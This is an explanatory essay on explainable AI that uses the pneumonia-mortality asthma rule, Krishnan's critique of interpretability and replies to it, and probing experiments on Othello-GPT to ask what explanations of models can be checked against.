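# Can explanations of a model's reasoning be checked against ground truth, and is interpretability the right goal?

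## What does it mean to explain a model, and what could an explanation be checked against?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour mostly from examples rather than from written instructions. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate risks. Chatbots are much larger models of the same general kind. Interpretability, which many writers also call explainability, is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Regulators want it so that they can audit models for safety and fairness (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*), and companies want it partly to learn about their own data.

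An explanation of a model is a claim that can be true or false. Checking it requires ground truth, meaning a fact that people know independently of the claim. The term is common in remote sensing, where an analyst who thinks a patch of a satellite image is maple forest can send somebody to look at the trees. It is much less obvious what to check an explanation of a model against. One could use the model's arithmetic, the part of the world its data came from, or the reasons an expert would give, and the same explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another.

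### A model of pneumonia deaths

In the 1990s researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record held 46 features, which are the properties of a case that go into the model, such as the patient's age, heart rate or history of asthma. Each record also held the target, which is what the model has to predict. In this study the target was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did.

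A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with arbitrary weights and corrects them repeatedly. The program predicts an outcome for each patient, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The group trained one neural network by passing 9,847 patient records through it 20,000 times, which took about a day on a workstation. They kept back the other 4,352 records to test the finished models.

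That network was tiny, with about 600 weights in all. Each of its eight intermediate units multiplied every input by a weight, added up the results and passed the sum through a smooth curve. An output unit then combined the eight. Anyone who had the weights could recompute any patient's score by hand. Even so, Cooper and colleagues listed it as a weakness of neural networks that people find it hard to inspect a trained one and see what it has learned. The eight units need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise, such as frailty. Training produces learned categories, which are groupings of inputs that the model treats alike, whether or not people have a name for them. A model is opaque when all its calculations are available but are too many, and too unlike human concepts, for a person to follow. Large language models, the models behind chatbots, have billions of weights, so full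 access to the numbers helps even less.

The project also tried a program that learned rules in readable form. One rule, printed in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. Another rule, which became famous, was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program learned it from one of the pneumonia datasets. The rule reflected a real pattern, even though doctors regard asthma as a danger in pneumonia. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died.

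The group assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They judged the networks too risky for a trial on real patients and used logistic regression, a much simpler formula, even though it was less accurate. On one dataset, the networks had scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on a standard measure, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The group knew several ways to repair the asthma rule, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

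Two decades later Caruana, who had worked on the original study, and his new co-authors returned to the same 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. Such a model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart rate) + …

The full version had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph or heat map. It reached 0.857 on the measure just described, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that averages many decision trees. Its output for each patient is a score in log odds, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability. For instance, a baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age term is about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for a patient of 86, so with everything else at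 the average, age alone moves the predicted risk from roughly 8% to 14%. The asthma term was again negative.

### Kinds of explanation

The additive model needs no separate explanation, because anyone can read the model itself. Most models can't be read this way, and researchers have built many methods to explain them. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces from a trained model. Surveys classify the methods differently. Subhash and colleagues distinguish explanations that are themselves small working models, explanations that score features, and explanations that pick out representative examples from the data. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey about language models, sorts methods partly by whether they explain a single output (local) or the model's overall behaviour (global). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that treat the model as a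 black box from methods that look inside it. The table lists the main kinds, with made-up examples in the right-hand column.

| Kind | How it works | What a doctor might get |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | The model has a form that people can read, such as a short set of rules or a sum of separate terms. | The graph of the asthma term |
| Local surrogate, such as LIME | A program alters one input in many small ways, notes the model's outputs and fits a simple model that holds only near that input. | "For patients much like this one, asthma takes 0.2 off the score" |
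| Feature attribution, such as SHAP | A method gives each feature a score for its importance to an output; SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features. | Age +0.3, asthma −0.2, and so on for every feature |
| Saliency map | A method highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. | A chest X-ray with a bright patch over one lung |
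| Counterfactual | A search finds a small change to the input that would have changed the output. | "Without asthma, this patient would have counted as high risk" |
| Representative examples | A method selects cases from the data that typify the model's behaviour. | Five earlier patients with similar records |
| Analysis of internal components | Researchers test what information a layer of the network carries, or trace which parts (a circuit) carry out a behaviour. | A hidden unit that responds to lung disease |
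| The model's own account | A user asks a language model for its reasons, and it writes some. | A paragraph that mentions the asthma |

These are answers to different questions, and people want them for different purposes. A loan applicant who asks what to change needs a short list on which every item would alter the decision, as Subhash and colleagues observe, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept false leads if the list misses nothing. The methods can also disagree about a single output. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers language models that decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. It compares the features the models rated as important with the features they changed when they had to produce a counterfactual. Rewording the prompt did not consistently make the two agree. If one method ranks asthma as the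 most important feature and another finds that the smallest change that flips the decision is to the patient's age, a doctor has two explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

### The model, the world and the reasons

One way to check the explanation "asthma lowered this patient's score" against the model's computation is to change the asthma entry from yes to no, leave the other entries alone and run the model again. In an additive model, the difference in score comes only from the asthma term and any pair terms that involve asthma, so it can be read off the graphs. The same test is possible with a neural network, but the result may depend on all the other entries, so it may not hold for another patient.

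Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and it is a matter of degree. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a few counterexamples should not be enough to call a method unfaithful.

An explanation can also be checked against the real-world process that produced the data. That process includes the disease as well as decisions about whom to admit, how to treat them and what to write down. In the pneumonia records, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, usually means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The additive model lowers its risk estimate for those patients. Caruana and colleagues read this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient has a recorded rate between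 40 and 120, the range where most people's heart rates usually fall. An explanation that cites either feature could be perfectly faithful to the model and still reflect how staff kept records more than how patients' kidneys or hearts were working.

The remaining candidate is the set of reasons that a competent person would accept. A doctor can explain why an asthmatic patient with pneumonia is in danger in a way that other doctors would endorse, and researchers can collect such explanations as a standard. Ambsdorf works with one such benchmark, e-ViL, for models that answer questions about images and justify their answers in words. Its builders trained the models on explanations written by people and asked participants to rate the results. The ratings were generally good, but they measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility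 is also a lower bar than competence, since a rater can find a bad reason convincing. Ambsdorf quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with correct argumentation for the task. A model can reach the right answer by a route unrelated to the textbook argument. If it then gives the textbook argument as its explanation, that explanation correctly justifies the answer but misdescribes how the model reached it.

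The asthma rule is the reverse case, faithful but thoroughly implausible. Its implausibility was useful because it made doctors notice the rule. A method that rewarded explanations for sounding like a doctor's would have tended to leave it out.

### What the asthma rule was true of

The statement "asthma lowers the score" is true of the additive model, and anyone can confirm it from the graph. Caruana and colleagues claim only that the graphs accurately explain their models' predictions. They note that the predictions rest on correlation, and that retraining with different features would change some of the graphs.

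It is also true of the records, since asthmatic patients in these hospitals did die less often. Later data show something similar. In *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, Zein and Erzurum compared 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all Americans in hospital in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. They left out current and former smokers. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.41 times as high for the asthmatic patients, according to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017).

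As medical advice it is false. The project wanted to know who would survive at home, and its data covered only people in hospital. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) puts the error in terms of two questions, which one can write as two probabilities:

P(death | asthma, usual hospital care)

P(death | asthma, sent home)

The model estimates a patient's risk under current care. A doctor deciding whether to admit the patient also needs to know the risk without that care. The two may be close for a healthy 25-year-old and far apart for anyone whose good prospects depend on treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) notes more generally that a patient may be rated low risk precisely because current care is adequate, so withdrawing that care in response to the prediction makes the prediction unreliable.

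Testing the model more carefully would not have exposed this error, because the test patients had received the same hospital care as the training patients. Ambrosino and colleagues report one set of rules that labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk. Of those, 15 died, which met the 1% death rate that the clinicians had asked for. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the error to the choice of target. The label was death under the care that each patient actually got, but the quantity of interest was death under equal care for everyone, which nobody had recorded. Cooper and colleagues considered the ideal experiment, randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, but rejected it as unethical.

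So the most important ground truth was unavailable, and even the usual explanation of why asthmatic patients survived is less certain than its fame suggests. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for the intensive-care explanation, and *Target specification bias* calls it the "likely cause", based on conversations with physicians. In the 2012 data, asthmatic patients had lower odds of admission to intensive care (0.80 times those of other patients, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.99). Zein and Erzurum suspect that the immune activity typical of asthma helps to clear infections. Age may also matter, since Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues found in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* that their 139 asthmatic patients averaged 57 years old, compared with 66 for the others. This difference could help explain a rule based on asthma alone, though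 less so the additive model's result, because that model has a separate term for age. And if doctors admit asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution, the admitted patients will seem more likely to survive.

None of this refutes the intensive-care explanation for the 1980s, because the later study pooled three infections and hospital practice may have changed in the quarter-century between. But someone can know exactly what a model computes, and that the pattern is really in the records, and still be guessing about its cause. Whichever guess is right, the advice to treat asthmatic patients at home is unsupported, because inpatient records contain no evidence about home treatment. The further claim that these patients would do badly at home has to rest on what doctors know about asthma.

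Repairing the model shows the same gap. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for such edits, removes the effect of asthma from a similar model, and says further experiments are needed to see whether the model requires more adjustment. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* criticizes the whole approach because patching the weights leaves the model answering the wrong question, an objection I find hard to dispute.

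The edit makes the model match doctors' reasons but fit the records less closely, and it adds no information about what happens to asthmatic patients at home. Nobody knows the right value for the asthma term. The model also gives lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but want an investigation before anyone edits those terms.

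The case raises two questions. The first is which of these links anyone can establish: from an explanation to the model's computation, from the computation to the world, or from either of them to reasons a person could accept. The second is whether establishing them should be the goal. Reading the rules alerted the doctors to asthma. But Cooper et al. and Ambrosino et al. had both written down the dangerous assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. They identified it by thinking about where the data came from, without looking inside a model. Cooper et al. also proposed a trial that would give the decision aid to some doctors and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial could show whether the aid was safe to use even if nobody understood how it worked.

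## Why does Krishnan argue that interpretability is the wrong goal?

The trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed would have compared patients' outcomes without examining the inside of the network. The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended a similar attitude towards machine learning in general in *Against Interpretability: a Critical Examination* (2020). She denies that opacity is a problem in its own right. She argues that people want models to be reliable and fair and to fit in with other evidence, and that they should pursue those goals by whatever means work, which may or may not include making a model understandable.

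### From unclear terms to separate goals

Krishnan first objects that the term "interpretable" is unclear. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper of the same title, reports her complaint that the word roughly means understandable to the people who use a model, which helps little until someone says what understanding an algorithm involves. It is also unclear whether people should understand the prediction, the workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Someone who has followed every step of the pneumonia network's arithmetic understands its workings but may still not know whether the patient can safely go home.

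Four years earlier, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers often declared a model interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. It can mean that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, or that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It can also refer to the training method, for instance when a proof guarantees that training will settle on a single solution.

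A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Researchers understand how training works for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, but nobody can work through a linear model with a vast number of features. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

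Lipton also anticipated part of Krishnan's case. He pointed out that if trusting a model just means being confident that it performs well, then an accurate enough model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. But he read the demand for interpretability as a sign that accuracy leaves something out. For example, a hiring model should find productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to express ethics as a quantity to maximise. So he asked researchers to say which kind of interpretability they mean and, for post-hoc explanations, to show that the method achieves a stated purpose. Krishnan goes further and rejects interpretability as a requirement. The vagueness of the word can't justify that by itself, since "fair" is also hard to define and she still wants models to be fair.

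Krishnan's argument depends more on her distinction between causes and justifications. Suppose a person explains her answer to a question by describing how her neurons fired. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't give her reason for the answer. Krishnan thinks the same holds for neural networks. In the words Pedeferri quotes, the causal process inside a network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations".

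One can see the gap by writing down what each kind of account would establish:

- Given these inputs, this network outputs a 3% risk of death.
- This patient's risk of death is about 3%.

A full trace of the weights proves the first statement, but the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, and more detail about the weights won't provide one.

Finally, Krishnan argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fair or trustworthy decisions. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* similarly distinguishes the proximate aim of explanation methods, which is to explain some aspect of a model, from people's ultimate aims in using them. Since interpretability is only a means on this view, Krishnan considers each end in turn and asks whether something else would achieve it.

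### Three ends and their substitutes

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reports her treatment of three ends and replies to each.

Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can give the reasons. If reliabilism is right, a doctor can justifiably believe the output of a reliable enough model even if the model is opaque. This would contradict the common claim that she needs an explanation first.

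Buijsman replies that a model's general reliability may not be enough in a particular case. Models do worse on unusual inputs, and a doctor would like to know whether the model has failed on the patient in front of her. He expects Krishnan to answer with outlier detection programs, which flag inputs unlike the training data and need no explanation of the model. He agrees that such programs exist, but a flag shows only that a case is unusual. The model may be right about one unusual patient and badly wrong about another, and telling these cases apart may require some insight into how it reached its output. Buijsman leaves open whether explanations actually help people catch more mistakes, since that is partly an empirical question.

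His reply assumes that the doctor can recognise a good basis for a prediction when she sees one. The philosopher Robbins argued in 2019 that this assumption makes machine learning unnecessary, because people who already know which considerations are acceptable can write them into a transparent program. Buijsman rejects this because people are good at judging things for which they can't write rules. Most people can tell whether someone drives well, but very few could specify how to drive. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that people may know the acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and test scores, and still want a model to find the best way to combine them. The pneumonia case supports both points, since the doctors saw at once that asthma was a bad reason to send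 someone home, though none of them could have written a formula for the risk of death.

**Preventing discrimination.** Krishnan suggests that people can check a model for discrimination without looking inside it, by comparing its outcomes for different groups, searching its training data for bias and perhaps testing it on synthetic data. Krishnan still calls interpretability "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination". In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, a later reply to critics of explainability, Buijsman (2026) notes that techniques also exist for correcting biases in models that nobody can explain.

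Buijsman mostly agrees with Krishnan about discrimination, but he worries that outcome measures may miss some problems and that people might catch more of them with a transparent model. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss illness in Black patients. The refusal rates fit both possibilities. A full view of the model's workings would too, because someone has to examine patients to find out whether the measure tracks sickness. An explanation could at most help investigators find the right measure to check, so Krishnan seems to have the stronger argument on discrimination.

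A doctor needs to reconcile her own opinion with the model's output. Krishnan thinks it matters most which indicators each of them uses. If the doctor used the X-ray and the model used blood tests, their agreement should make her more confident, since the sources are independent. If both used the blood tests, agreement suggests that the doctor is interpreting the tests well, but it adds less evidence about the patient.

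Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a positive verdict from either source is four times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it. One positive verdict raises the probability of disease to about 31%. A second positive verdict raises it to 64% if the two sources' errors are independent, but leaves it at 31% if the second source merely repeats the first.

According to Krishnan, people can find out which indicators a model tracks by studying its training data and testing how it responds to changes, without following its calculations. Buijsman objects that a list of indicators doesn't settle a disagreement. When two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, they ask each other why and judge whose argument is better. Agreement can also mislead, for instance if a doctor and a model share a bias.

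Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a disagreement of this kind. Herbert, a human resources manager, puts April, a Black applicant, among his top three candidates for a management job. A hiring program that an independent watchdog accredited as reliable ranks her lower, though still in the top ten. Her grades from Yale, her foreign language and her work abroad impressed Herbert, and the program used all of these too. It may have detected that people with this combination soon leave for better jobs. It may also be biased against women of colour. Herbert can't tell which, so any decision he makes about April will be arbitrary.

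Baum and colleagues concede that it sometimes helps Herbert to go with whichever of them has the better track record. But the two records may be equally good, and for a task like hiring it can be hard to say what counts as a success. Krishnan's substitute looks weakest here, because Herbert could know every indicator the program tracks and be no closer to a decision. If he learned instead that the program had counted April's qualifications against her because such people tend to leave, he could check this by looking up how long similar employees had stayed.

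Krishnan concedes two further uses for interpretability. Scientists who want causal explanations and discoveries from machine learning may need it. The public may also refuse to accept opaque models in some settings, even where belief in the outputs would be justified without an explanation, partly because experts keep calling for explainable models. She writes that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Buijsman adds more goals, such as letting people contest decisions, holding someone accountable and finding bugs. He says that he has answered arguments against requiring explanations but hasn't given a positive argument for requiring them.

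In his 2026 paper, Buijsman distinguishes two senses of justification that the debate tends to conflate. Epistemic justification concerns whether someone has good grounds for a belief, such as the belief that a patient is at low risk, while normative justification concerns whether it is acceptable to use the model. Reliabilism addresses only the epistemic question. The normative question depends on the resulting decisions, and an accurate model may not lead to good ones, because the people using it may ignore it or rely on it too much. He concludes that the final decision needs explaining. An opaque model may help a person reach that decision, provided that the person can explain it without referring to the model. This demand is much weaker than the one Krishnan attacked, and she could probably accept much of it.

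### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find Krishnan's claim that opacity-related problems have other solutions "compelling". But they don't think it follows that researchers should stop trying to define interpretability, and they offer their own definition. Their definition rests on the claim that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are.

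They argue that philosophers of science have spent decades working out what an explanation is, and that the standard accounts apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four density categories.

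| Account | What an explanation consists of | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid argument from particular facts and at least one law | The weights, the network's structure and the numbers that encode the image together entail the output "dense" |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the event probable | The training procedure and the training images make it probable that the outputs are accurate |
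| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that led to the event | Signals pass from unit to unit and layer to layer until an output appears |
| New mechanist | The parts and activities that regularly produce the event | The units and layers, and what each of them does between input and output |

Erasmus and colleagues say that, under each account, an explanation remains an explanation when it becomes more complex. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. For instance, if a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when a thousand more detailed laws replace the original one. The argument is still valid, but it is very hard to follow. The added complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person.

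They define interpretation as converting an explanation into one that is easier to understand. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so −3 and 3 both give 3. The full explanation uses the function h(x) = |x|. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler f(x) = x, which is correct for all of them. LIME's local models work similarly but are usually only approximate.

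Erasmus and colleagues partly answer Krishnan's complaint about vocabulary by specifying what interpretation applies to and what it should achieve. They don't explain what makes an explanation understandable, and they accept that this differs between, say, an engineer and a radiologist.

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, the philosopher Yunus Prasetya objects that they left out an important account, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. On this account, explanations are good to the extent that they derive many different phenomena from a few strict patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for planets, projectiles and tides. By contrast, if every weight in the mammogram network counts as a premise, the network uses an enormous number of premises to reach conclusions that are all about pictures of breasts. So on Kitcher's account, complexity does make things less explainable, and large networks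 are not explainable. Prasetya suggests asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, accept that suggestion but not the objection. They reply that Kitcher's explanations are themselves deductive arguments, so a clumsy argument that unifies very little is still an explanation, though an unimpressive one. They add that unification is a property of whole theories, and that research on neural networks has plenty of it. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, works for many kinds of model, and the 18-layer design can sort images into over 1,000 categories. This last point is true but addresses a different question. Gradient descent helps explain how networks in general come to fit their data, but not why this network classified this mammogram as dense.

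Andrés Páez makes a more damaging objection in *Axe the X in XAI*. He argues that the claim that networks are explainable is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that people can always give a true account that meets philosophers' standards. Carl Hempel, who devised the deductive-nomological account of explanation, insisted that laws be general, but a list of one network's weights is a long list of particular facts.

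Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would produce equivalent models. This seems wrong, since anyone with the model's files can read its weights, even if the training data don't determine them. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" and would judge understanding by how successfully a person can use the system, which brings him fairly close to Krishnan's interest in results.

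Krishnan's argument is largely unaffected even if Erasmus and colleagues are right. The conclusion of their deductive explanation is that the network output "dense", whereas the radiologist wants to know whether the tissue is dense. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, prefers to interpret explanations of models in non-causal terms, but the same problem remains, because a mathematical fact about the network is still a fact about the network. The inductive-statistical explanation does give the radiologist a reason to believe the outputs, since its conclusion is that they are probably accurate. But it depends on knowing how the developers trained the network and on what images, which is the sort of support Krishnan already recommends.

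### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

If explanations of a model's workings don't justify its decisions, one response is to work on the justification directly, which Babic and colleagues propose under the name of justifiability. They start from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have had a test without putting anyone at risk.

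Babic and colleagues say that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. LIME's linear model is like a straight line that touches a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They argue that people affected by a decision are owed a normative reason instead. They compare this to an appeal in an American federal court, where the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. She doesn't try to find out what the trial judge was really thinking.

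Babic and colleagues favour an account on which an algorithm is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Suppose an algorithm places Tom low in the queue for a kidney. An adequate justification would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would probably live with it. It might also include absolute rules, such as that race must never count. They think people have to write this justification themselves, because they doubt that a machine can decide which moral principles to adopt. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if it is hard to understand.

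They also argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. A simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs might weigh all the right factors but also cut a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. They are right, but the example also counts against their proposal. An opaque algorithm could contain the same flaw, and the hospital could defend it in good faith by citing need and survival. That defense would sound just as convincing, but it would justify a different algorithm. To discover the flaw, someone would have to test the model by changing only the patient's car and checking whether the output changes.

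The kidney queue raises the same difficulty. Babic and colleagues imagine 50 young, healthy Black patients queued behind 50 older white patients in poor health, and find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place there. If coin flips had produced the same order, they allow that one could defend it as procedurally neutral, though they think a lottery would usually be wrong for kidneys. The two queues differ only in how they came about, so any justification that treats them differently needs information about causes. The appeal court example also has limits, according to a footnote, because evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant.

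### Can a cause supply a reason?

Krishnan's claim that causes do not "straightforwardly" map on to justifications is weaker than the claim that they never do. Her examples show that an account of causes isn't by itself a justification. They don't show that it can't be part of one. The missing part is a premise about the world:

1. The model's output in this case depended on feature F.
2. Where people will use the model, F is a good indicator of the outcome.
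3. So the output gives some reason to expect that outcome.

An explanation can provide only the first premise. The second has to come from medicine, studies of patients, or other knowledge of the subject, and it may be true in one setting and false in another. In the asthma case, the first premise was true of the model and the second was true for hospital care, but nobody had evidence that the second was true for patients at home. Cause and justification are therefore linked, but someone has to argue for the link in each case.

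Causal information is also better for undermining a justification than for providing one. Learning that a trial judge took a bribe is enough to reopen the case, however well she argued, but learning that she took none doesn't make her ruling sound. Similarly, Herbert would learn something important if he found that April's ranking depended on her college, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues point out that such features can stand in for race, and that seeing them together could prompt him to check how the program rates otherwise similar candidates.

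The comparison with neurons is persuasive partly because neurons are such a low level of description. "I thought it was raining because I saw people with wet umbrellas" gives both a cause and a reason. "The score went down because the patient has asthma" is closer to that sentence than to a list of firing neurons. Krishnan's proposal for reconciling evidence, which is to test which features a classifier tracks, produces statements of this kind. She is therefore offering an alternative to interpretability if the term means following a model's calculations step by step, but recommending a form of it if the term means understanding why a model gave its output. The dispute is partly about the word's meaning, as her first complaint suggests.

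Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can give the model's reasons. Baum and colleagues think they can. They count any information that plays the right role in determining an output as a motivating reason, whether or not the system is aware of it, and they hold that motivating reasons belong to both explanation and justification. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that a reason explanation must show a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view, and that an opaque model has no recognisable beliefs or concerns. He would call the explanations causal, and he warns that talk of reasons may lead people to rely on models too much. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that giving reasons also regulates people's later decisions, which AI explanations don't do for models. Someone who tells an applicant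 that she lacked experience is under some pressure to apply the same standard to the next one, but a program that draws a heat map puts no such pressure on the model it explains.

Graff may well be right about the word "reason", but the argument from F to the outcome doesn't depend on that word. A thermometer has no reasons for its reading, but someone who learns that it is in direct sunlight has good grounds to discount the reading.

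The argument also doesn't require certainty about what happened inside the model. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, observes that purely human science draws conclusions that might be wrong too, and that it may be too much to demand full transparency from AI before trusting it. The first premise can be merely probable, though the conclusion will then be less certain as well. The argument will still need the second premise however much explanation methods improve.

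Krishnan's substitutes have a comparable weakness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) responds to the view that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic and judged by success on proxy tasks. It argues that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real objective. Accuracy tests and fairness measures are proxies in this sense. The pneumonia rules passed their tests, but no one learned from those tests what happens to patients at home. A trial like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed would come closer to the real objective. But Herbert has a single applicant and no agreed way to score a good hire. No trial will help him in time, so finding out what the program's ranking depended on may be the best check he has.

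## Do a model's learned categories correspond to anything in the world?

When an explanation cites a feature such as asthma, people at least know what to investigate. But a neural network that works on pixels or words forms its own categories, and nobody labels them. Someone who claims that such a network has learned what a tumour looks like could mean any of these things:

- People can read the category out of the network's internal states. The usual test is a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict the category from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. The probe should beat a similar probe on an untrained network, because even random calculations preserve some information about the input.
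- The network uses the category. A successful probe doesn't show this, since a network can carry information that makes no difference to its output. Researchers have to alter the activations that encode the category and check that the output changes as it should.
- The category matches a real division in the world. Experiments on the network can't establish this by themselves. It takes independent evidence about tumours, preferably from hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

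These claims are easy to confuse. A network might accurately encode each patient's sex but not use it, or rely heavily on a category that only reflects which machine took the picture.

### A board that nobody described

The board game Othello is one of the few settings where researchers can check all three claims. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, without the board, the disc colours or the rules, and learned to predict the next square.

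After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. Memorising games alone could not explain this, because another version trained without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The group then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the network, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The board could therefore be decoded from the trained network's activations, though it was apparently not encoded linearly.

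The group tested whether the network used the board by editing it. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there, and let the network finish its calculation. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they counted the moves the network wrongly included or left out under the edited board. It averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, whereas its unedited predictions would have averaged 2.68. The group also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, which is an especially convincing test because the training games contained no such boards. The averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

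Researchers first probed Othello-GPT for the colour of each disc, which was slightly the wrong category. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", while the best linear probe for colours reached 75%. Flipping a disc in the model's representation now took a single addition to the activations at each layer, and left an average of 0.10 errors. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but "mine" and "yours" are much closer to how the network represents the board. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong category.

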